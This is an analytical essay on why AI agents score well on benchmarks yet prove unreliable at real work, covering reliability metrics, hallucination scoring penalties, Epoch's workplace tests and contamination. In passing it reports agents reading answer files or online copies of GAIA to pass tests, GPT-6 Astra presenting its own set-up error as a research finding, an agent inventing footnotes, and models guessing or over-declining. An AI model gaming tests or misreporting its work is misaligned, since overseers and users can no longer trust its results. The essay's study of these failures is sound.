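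If a task's answer key violates the policy, an agent that follows the policy fails the task. If the agent was rightly confident, it also looks overconfident. In an earlier round of the study, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored better when the faulty tasks were excluded. Its accuracy rose from 51.6% on all 50 tasks to 67.7% on the 26 sound ones, which implies that it passed only about a third of its attempts at the faulty tasks. Its calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and its discrimination from 0.62 to 0.75, while its safety score rose only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95.

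Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all the models and improved predictability and safety in almost every case. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. An agent that fails an impossible task on every run already counts as perfectly consistent, so removing that task does not raise its consistency score. The faulty tasks had made agents look worse at judging their own work than they were, but do not explain why agents gave different results on different runs.

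The team also fixed its GAIA tests before the final version. Agents had been able to read the correct answers in a file stored next to the question, or find copies of the benchmark online. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites that host copies. An agent that looks up the answer can seem both accurate and consistent, so the repaired tests are more reliable than the original ones.

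### Does the conclusion hold?

Whether reliability has improved "slightly" depends partly on how improvement is measured. A reliability score that starts at 0.8 has less room to rise than an accuracy score that starts at 50%, so it is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score each has closed. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the error rate on GAIA fell by more than half, while the gap in overall reliability shrank by only about a quarter, which supports the team's conclusion. On τ-bench, however, the error rate fell by 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and the reliability gap shrank by 40%, so reliability improved nearly as much as accuracy.

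The τ-bench results are also less precise than they look. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each would make 130, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs, an outcome consistency of 0.795 for GPT-5.2 means that all runs agreed on 20 tasks, and GPT-5.5's 0.829 means that they agreed on 21. The apparent improvement in consistency is therefore a difference of one task. GAIA provides stronger evidence because it has 165 tasks, but it is only one benchmark. The team describes the two benchmarks together as a narrow slice of what agents do.

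The fault test probably produced too few errors to show much. In the team's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore sees an error in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and an agent that makes ten calls sees none about four times in five. High scores on this test are weak evidence that agents can cope with an unreliable service. The finding about rewording is better supported because every reworded run tests it.

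Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back. Companies usually make agents more reliable by changing the scaffold, for example by adding retries, automatic checks or points where a person must approve an action. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, criticised an early version of the study for saying little about these choices. The results describe models in one plain set-up, so a carefully built product could do better. Products that let the model choose its words more freely could also do worse, because the study used a setting that removes this major source of variation.

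The same reviewer objected to weighting the metrics equally. A bank cares far more about forbidden transactions than about fluctuating computing costs, and if some metrics rise and fall together, the average counts the same quality twice. Outcome consistency, which is what most users would mean by reliability, makes up only one ninth of the overall score, the same as resource consistency. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) draws on the Princeton metrics but does not combine them. It recommends setting a minimum for each metric before testing begins, which is more useful than an average to a company deciding whether to use an agent.

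The overall score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises when it solves more tasks. An agent that always states its true average success rate scores higher still, even though it gives every task the same estimate. At GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench, that strategy would score 0.837, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. Part of the measured gain in reliability is therefore a gain in accuracy. This flaw makes recent progress in reliability look larger, so it cannot explain why the measured progress was so small.

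Variation is sometimes useful. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be bad at its job, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. The Princeton team suggests leaving the metrics for action sequences out of the score when variety is welcome. This changes little on GAIA, where the improvement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash rises from about 0.06 to 0.07. Leaving out outcome consistency is harder to justify for tasks like those in GAIA and τ-bench, because each has a correct result, however the agent gets there.

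In *New Paper*, an essay on the early version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed how they might be wrong. They had fixed the metrics before running the experiments so that the results could not influence the choice, but they granted that the choice was partly subjective. They also noted that if agents became accurate enough to almost never fail, it would hardly matter whether their failures were predictable. For unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences, they put the required accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach it. Reliability could also be improving quickly even if it was improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their data reached perfect reliability in three years, but they did not believe that forecast because they expected each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about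 as hard as the one before.

### Newer models

The newest models on the tracker date from spring 2026, and the airline tasks may not be hard enough to reveal much about later ones. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page covers a successor to the same test. The best airline score there in November 2026 was 80%, set by GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. Other researchers have since repeated different tasks many times, and their results suggest some recent models are much steadier.

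The largest of these tests, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task, averaged over the tasks, was only 12%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs, and its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 47%. Requiring 20 successes in a row therefore lowered GPT-5.2's score by about three quarters and GPT-6 Astra's by about a fifth. The estimates are slightly too high for both models, since GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on only 9% of the tasks, but this bias is far too small to explain the difference between them.

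That is a much bigger change than anything on the Princeton tracker, and it is evidence against extending the team's conclusion to the models of late 2026. But the change doesn't extend to every recent model. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, solved 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but had only an 18% chance of 20 successes in a row. The test also leaves out rewording and stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether models have improved on those too.

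Agents are less steady on programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each engineering task, in code they had not seen before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but did so on all five attempts for only nine. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. Opus 5.5 had the higher share of perfect runs overall, 26.6% against 23.4%, so a user who chose between the two by accuracy would get the less dependable one. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual tasks, yet its total score was the most stable because higher scores on some tasks offset lower scores on others.

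Some models are much steadier than others when they repeat the same tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied between runs on 18% of 50 repeated tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. On a wider set of 87 tasks, the least steady model passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A single-run benchmark would count some of the 12 tasks it passed inconsistently as solved and others as failed, depending on chance.

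Some of the variation comes from the request rather than the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examined an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Using GPT-5, the agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. The study traces such failures to random events during a run, changes in the agent's plan, and instructions with more than one reasonable reading. If a user asks an agent to put a file "in the project folder" and there are two such folders, the agent may choose differently each time without making a reasoning error. Clearer instructions, or an agent that asks which folder the user means, would remove that kind of inconsistency without changing the model.

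## Do models know when they are wrong?

Errors take much less work to find when a model marks the answers that may be wrong. Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. If all 50 are among 100 entries it marked as doubtful, staff can find them by checking those 100. If it marks nothing, they must check all 1,000 or let errors through. At three minutes per check, the 100 marked entries take five hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

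Whether a model knows when it is wrong therefore depends mainly on its discrimination, which had not improved in every recent model the Princeton team tested. A model that marked 900 of the invoices as doubtful would save staff very little work, even if all 50 errors were among them.

### Why models guess

When a model produces a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

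"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, on a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the theory predicts that a model that has had only this stage of training will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

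Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks discourage that answer. These benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

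Guessing can raise a model's benchmark score without any added knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a model that knows 100 of the 198 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 51%. If it picks at random among the four options on the other 98, it scores about 63% but also gives about 73 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank that response below an answer containing hallucinations.

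### A penalty for wrong answers

The repair that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% confident gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), while one that is 60% confident loses 0.6 (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). The paper misprints the 3-point penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

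Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. They doubt that separate hallucination tests would change much while the most prominent benchmarks still reward guessing. Stating the threshold also lets researchers raise t from 0.5 to 0.9 and see whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of those right.

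The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but it shows only that there is an incentive to guess. How much of today's guessing comes from that incentive depends on how developers train their models. A penalty for wrong answers also cannot help a model that cannot distinguish its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and has the same confidence in every answer, it scores best at a confidence threshold of 75% by not answering any questions.

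There is some evidence that models show usable signs of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity and its replies to direct questions about its certainty helped predict whether it was right. Disagreement between repeated answers is another sign, as with the three birthdays. A user can check for it by asking the same question several times, though this will miss an error that the model makes every time.

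### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short answer that only an expert is likely to know. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models get no search engine or other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

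A second language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

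The denominator leaves out every correct answer, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. People can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

Those two figures can be very different. Suppose Model A gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets nine wrong and declines one. Its accuracy is 90%, and its hallucination rate is also 90%, because it gave wrong answers to nine of the ten questions it did not get right. Model B gets 50 right, gets five wrong and declines 45, so its hallucination rate is only 10%. Yet one in 11 of the answers each model gives is wrong (nine of 99 and five of 55). Model B is better at declining questions it cannot answer, but the answers it does give are no more reliable.

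When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, though its accuracy was lower, at 36%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy and net score.

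The table covers the four models whose full results can be worked out from the published figures. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score. The hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 and the accuracy for Opus 5.5 are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
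| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 38% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has more knowledge and so fewer occasions to guess. The same effect explains much of the past year's progress at the top of the ranking. The leading net score rose from 4.8 to 67, yet the current leader is no less prone to guessing than the first leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, which had a hallucination rate of about 49%. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the test use different questions, but a gain that large must come mostly from knowledge. Google's models improved instead by declining to answer far more often.

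### What caution costs

A model can reach a hallucination rate of zero by refusing every question. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the first round. No model came close to doing this, but a model with a low rate may still have withheld answers that were right.

Results from September 2026, on the older version of the test, suggest that Argon lost some accuracy in avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that it answered 50% of questions correctly, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model that is much weaker overall. GPT-6 Astra reached 63%. Per 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon and about 12 more wrong ones, so their net scores were almost equal, at 43 for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Argon.

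Guessing less does not always lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Wrong answers fell from about 38 per 100 questions to 19. The newer model may still have withheld some right answers but made up for them by knowing more. To count the withheld answers, a tester would have to run the same model twice, once allowing it to decline and once telling it to answer every question.

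Which model is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 is well ahead. With a penalty of 3, it is roughly level with Carbon, both in the mid-40s. With a penalty of 9, which suits a user who wants answers only at 90% confidence, Argon scores about 30, Carbon about 20 and Fable 5.2 about minus 30. These scores assume that the models would behave the same under every penalty. They might not, because the test's instructions favour declining over a wrong answer but give no confidence threshold. It is therefore unclear whether a model that is 60% sure should answer, which is the ambiguity Kalai and colleagues wanted to remove.

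The same model can also be more or less likely to guess depending on the effort setting a user chooses. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

Caution has less of a downside when a model can look things up, because it can search for the information it lacks. But a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing, and a model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the test, gives the example of a question about MCP, which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol. A model without knowledge of the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

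### Judging a long piece of work

A report or a legal memo makes many claims, so there is no single answer to be confident about. Kalai and colleagues count such a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. Under the strict definition, almost any long document is probably wrong. If a document makes 200 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 13%. A warning that the document may contain mistakes would be accurate but would not help anyone find them.

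A model can help the reader more by marking or leaving out its weakest claims. Suppose 190 of a report's 200 claims are each 99.9% likely to be right and the other ten are each 80% likely. The report has a 9% chance of being free of errors. Without the ten doubtful claims, the chance is 83%. The model has to identify those ten, so discrimination matters even more here than for short questions.

Omitting facts can also make a model's answers less useful. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test in Artificial Analysis' coding index, because it more often left key facts out of its responses. Caution may not have been the reason, but a reader who needed those facts would be missing them either way. Marking a claim as uncertain is often more useful than leaving it out, because the reader can then decide whether to check it.

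Some tests now penalise hallucinations in long work. In a benchmark of 120 legal tasks built with the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each document a model produces against the source material. Work that meets every requirement in the marking scheme still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This discourages padding a memo with doubtful claims, but does less to encourage declining a task altogether, since submitting nothing presumably also gets no credit.

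A model that guesses less on short questions may not be much more reliable on long tasks. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was little more than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of attempts that met every requirement on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, rose only from 27% to 31%. GDP.pdf tests much more than factual recall, and a model that recognises when it does not know a date can still miss a flaw in its own analysis.

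These benchmarks grade the finished work but don't test whether the model can judge it. To test this directly, researchers could give the model the marking scheme after it finishes, ask it to estimate its chance of having met each requirement, and compare those estimates with independent marks. They could then measure calibration and discrimination on each requirement, much as they do for short answers. Misunderstandings would probably be the hardest errors to catch. A model that misreads a contract clause while drafting a memo may well misread it again when checking the memo, and so rate its work too highly.

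## Why do models with top test scores still fall short at work?

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its staff's work and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. No model met that standard on any task, although several were at or near the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

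The October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models received about the same context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded models' work by hand against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

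In November Epoch tested newer models on its own work, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as "a new standard for professional work". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor.

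Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where the task called for judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

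A careful researcher who saw that a fifth of the answers were missing would have first looked for a fault in the set-up. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, because the runs had failed and only the explanation was wrong. Models are also poor judges of their own work in these tasks. Hong found that they relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

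The test had only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so a single bad run can move a model's average by several points. The results also reflect one organisation's standard, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops the tasks models can do will show a low pass rate.

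### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

A model can meet most of a rubric's requirements by meeting the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. If a rubric gives the directions and the experiments equal weight, a model that produces only the directions gets half the marks, although most of the work remains.

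One failure can also make the rest of the work useless. Astra's pilot experiment might have earned marks for its code, charts and write-up, but nobody could have used the conclusion. An employer who receives work that meets 13 of 20 requirements does not know which seven it fails, so someone has to check all 20.

Progress on a rubric can therefore go unnoticed at work for a long time and then matter suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, all of them essential, and a model meets each one independently with probability q. The chance that the work is acceptable is q²⁰:

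| Share of requirements met | Chance that all 20 are met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent. A model that understands the task tends to meet many of them together, so the true chances are higher than those at the top of the table, but the pattern is similar. Going from 65% to 82% is a large improvement in quality but makes almost no difference to someone who needs finished work, whereas going from 95% to 99% more than doubles the share of work that needs no repair. The chart-making task had already passed the point where better quality produces noticeably more finished work.

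### Other tests of real work

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 paid projects from freelance platforms such as Upwork, across 23 sectors including architecture, video editing, jewellery design and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a human professional's and decide whether a client would pay for the agent's work. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects (six) when the index began in late 2025, and on 4.17% (ten) in mid-2026. The later figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the models Epoch tested.

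Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, told HCAMag that agents complete parts of a project but rarely complete the whole project reliably. An agent can design a beautiful window, but no client will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong. Agents did better on logos because there are no measurements to get wrong, and evaluators sometimes preferred their logos to a professional's.

Models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. A typical task is to use reference files to produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck that would take an expert about seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which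 was which. In 2025 they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

Agents' Last Exam also tries to cover work across the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise both it and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of economic output or from the US government's list of occupations. They think many of those jobs will never justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields where they expect such models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and finance.

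### Why the numbers differ so much

The tests score the same kind of work by different rules. A model's market report might meet 13 of a client's 20 requirements, while a professional's report meets 12. The model would score 65% under Epoch's method and would probably win a GDPval comparison. But if the client would not pay for a report that misses seven requirements, it would score zero on the Remote Labor Index. All three results are correct, but only the Remote Labor Index result shows whether the client should use the report.

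A win over a professional is also a noisy measure. Two experts who judged the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave new experts a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the ratings favoured the model. The experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

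GDPval's own figures suggest that even a high win rate saves less time than one might expect. If experts used everything GPT-5 produced without reading it, the work would go 90 times faster. If they instead read each piece once, and did the job themselves whenever it was not good enough, it would go only 1.12 times as fast. The published ratios imply that reading and judging a piece takes about 28% as long as doing the job. If w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and the expert working alone takes one unit of time, then:

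time with the model = 0.28 + (1 − w)

For GPT-5, w was 0.39, so the job took 0.89 units. For the older GPT-4o, w was only 0.125, and using it made experts slower. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make the job only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still had to review everything. This estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh all the time saved.

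Performance also depends on the kind of work. GDPval tests models on producing files that office workers make, while the Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture and games, where agents have to handle specialised formats and make many parts fit together. Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx in November 2026 but called it bad at software engineering, and Epoch placed it 17 points behind Fable 5.2 that same month. An employer would learn more by testing models on a dozen of its own tasks than from either ranking.

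These differences explain why tests of real work disagree with each other. Additional reasons explain why ordinary benchmarks, on which the best models score near the top, make models look better than any of those tests do.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without being able to solve the problem. If a model can really solve a share a of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share c at random, its score is:

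a + c(1 − a)

If a model can solve 70% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to 20% of them, it scores 76%, because it gets the memorised questions right and solves 70% of the rest. At work, where nobody has published the answers, it still solves only 70% of similar questions. Memorisation also makes models harder to compare, because the share of memorised answers varies between models and developers seldom know it exactly.

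Researchers can look for contamination by testing a model on newer material of the same kind. Epoch did something similar with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old and that people have written about at length. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart report that it won 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. That setting is easier, and the best human players win about 95% of their games there, compared with 85% in the original. Relative to those players, Astra did at least as well on the sequel, which it knew less about, so memory of the original cannot explain its whole result.

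A sequel to a benchmark is an unusually good control for leaked questions, but most benchmarks don't have one. A developer who removes exact copies of the questions from the training data can still miss translations, paraphrases and discussions of the answers.

### Training towards the test

Even if no test questions leak, a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar problems. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school that teaches its pupils to pass the SAT. The pupils learn something, but their scores improve more than their other abilities do.

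Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites evidence that companies' selective reporting distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. The distortion can be large even if a company reports every score it publishes accurately. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and random variation gives the scores a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest score will be about three points above the versions' true level, and customers who use the top-scoring version will get no better performance than they would from the other nine.

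Training a model towards a test is harmless if the test matches the work the model will do. When Epoch dropped its chart-making task, it did not care how Fable 5.1 had learned to make charts. Problems arise when a developer trains a model to answer benchmark questions that each have one short answer, but the customer wants a report.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Developers want to run benchmarks often and automatically, which favours tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In an essay, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho described giving agents three pieces of his own work, none of which a program could easily grade. Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho would rather have rewritten from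 scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the text of an article into a publishing site but invented the footnotes.

The publishing job usually takes Ho two hours and is mostly tedious, but he thought agents had only a 10% chance of doing it alone by the end of 2026. He gave them the same chance on the website task and a 5% chance on the article task. Copying footnotes was among the harder tasks, which a benchmark of hard exam questions would not have shown.

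The same gap appears in software, where automatic grading works unusually well. METR found that code that passes its tests is often not fit to merge, meaning the project's maintainers would not add it to the shared code as it stands. Automated tests check what a program does in certain cases. Maintainers also have to read the code, extend it and repair it years later, so they reject a change that works but duplicates an existing function, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions. A benchmark that counts passed tests as successes therefore overstates how much finished work an agent delivers.

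In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) point out that most benchmarks test the parts of a data science project separately, whereas the work combines technical skill, analysis, communication and ethics. They instead used a rubric to grade 40 complete projects. Most recent models did well on the structured tasks, but models varied considerably in how far they could complete a whole project.

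### Missing context

A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it. At work, people spend much of their time finding out what a request means, where the data are and which past decisions still apply. Tasks in the GDPval benchmark are closer to exam questions than to everyday work in this respect. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's private software or talking to colleagues.

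Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helped by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find certain data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment covered only one model, from 2025, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size today.

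Giving a model more context does not always solve the problem. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments over two rounds, and the revisions fixed some faults in the article but introduced others. In October, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still crammed too much information into one graph, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart. The model had the information a new designer would have had, but it did not infer from the examples that Epoch leaves things out on purpose.

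### Faulty benchmarks

Some benchmarks contain errors, such as the 24 faulty tasks in the airline test that the Princeton team used. In October 2026 Epoch announced an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later it had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and it could not judge four others because too little information about them had been published. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are, but a buyer who relies on scores from the four that Epoch could not judge has to take them on trust.

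Errors in a test can raise or lower scores. A wrong answer key usually lowers a good model's score, so it cannot explain why models do better on tests than at work. A grader that accepts bad answers raises scores, as does an answer file that an agent can access.

### Does the test measure the ability?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to infer traits they cannot observe, such as extraversion. Kearns argues that benchmarks should also be checked for construct validity, because users care whether a model can do the mathematics in their taxes or insurance, not how it scores on a particular set of problems.

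GDPval shows how a score can mix several abilities. Its graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because its documents and slides looked better, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. When the researchers later gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its files for formatting errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points, although the instruction added no knowledge of law or nursing. That gain matters only to clients who care about presentation.

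Combining many benchmarks averages out their independent flaws, such as a few wrong answer keys, but does not remove a bias they all share. If they all favour clean tasks that a program can grade, their average will measure ability on clean tasks precisely but reveal little about ability on messy ones.

The choice of statistical method also affects what the average means. When researchers use the methods of human intelligence testing to look for common abilities behind benchmark scores, they find one dominant factor that seems to explain most of the differences between models. Kearns analysed a large collection of results for openly available models and concluded that this factor mostly reflected model size. His statistical model, which accounts for size separately, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that condenses a model's known scores into a few numbers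 and predicts from those. This comparison covered only benchmarks, so it does not establish how well the estimated abilities predict performance at work.

A single index can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points against 164 for Fable 5.1. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

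### Are the gaps closing?

Benchmark scores are still informative, since models that score higher are usually more useful too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Anyone waiting for an agent to fill in forms would notice that difference.

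If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, they give mixed evidence on whether gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index match gains on Epoch's own work. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the index score rose from 166 to 174 (the second figure is from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and the average on Epoch's work rose from 65% to 82%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index score rose by roughly five points, but the average on Epoch's work stayed at 65%.

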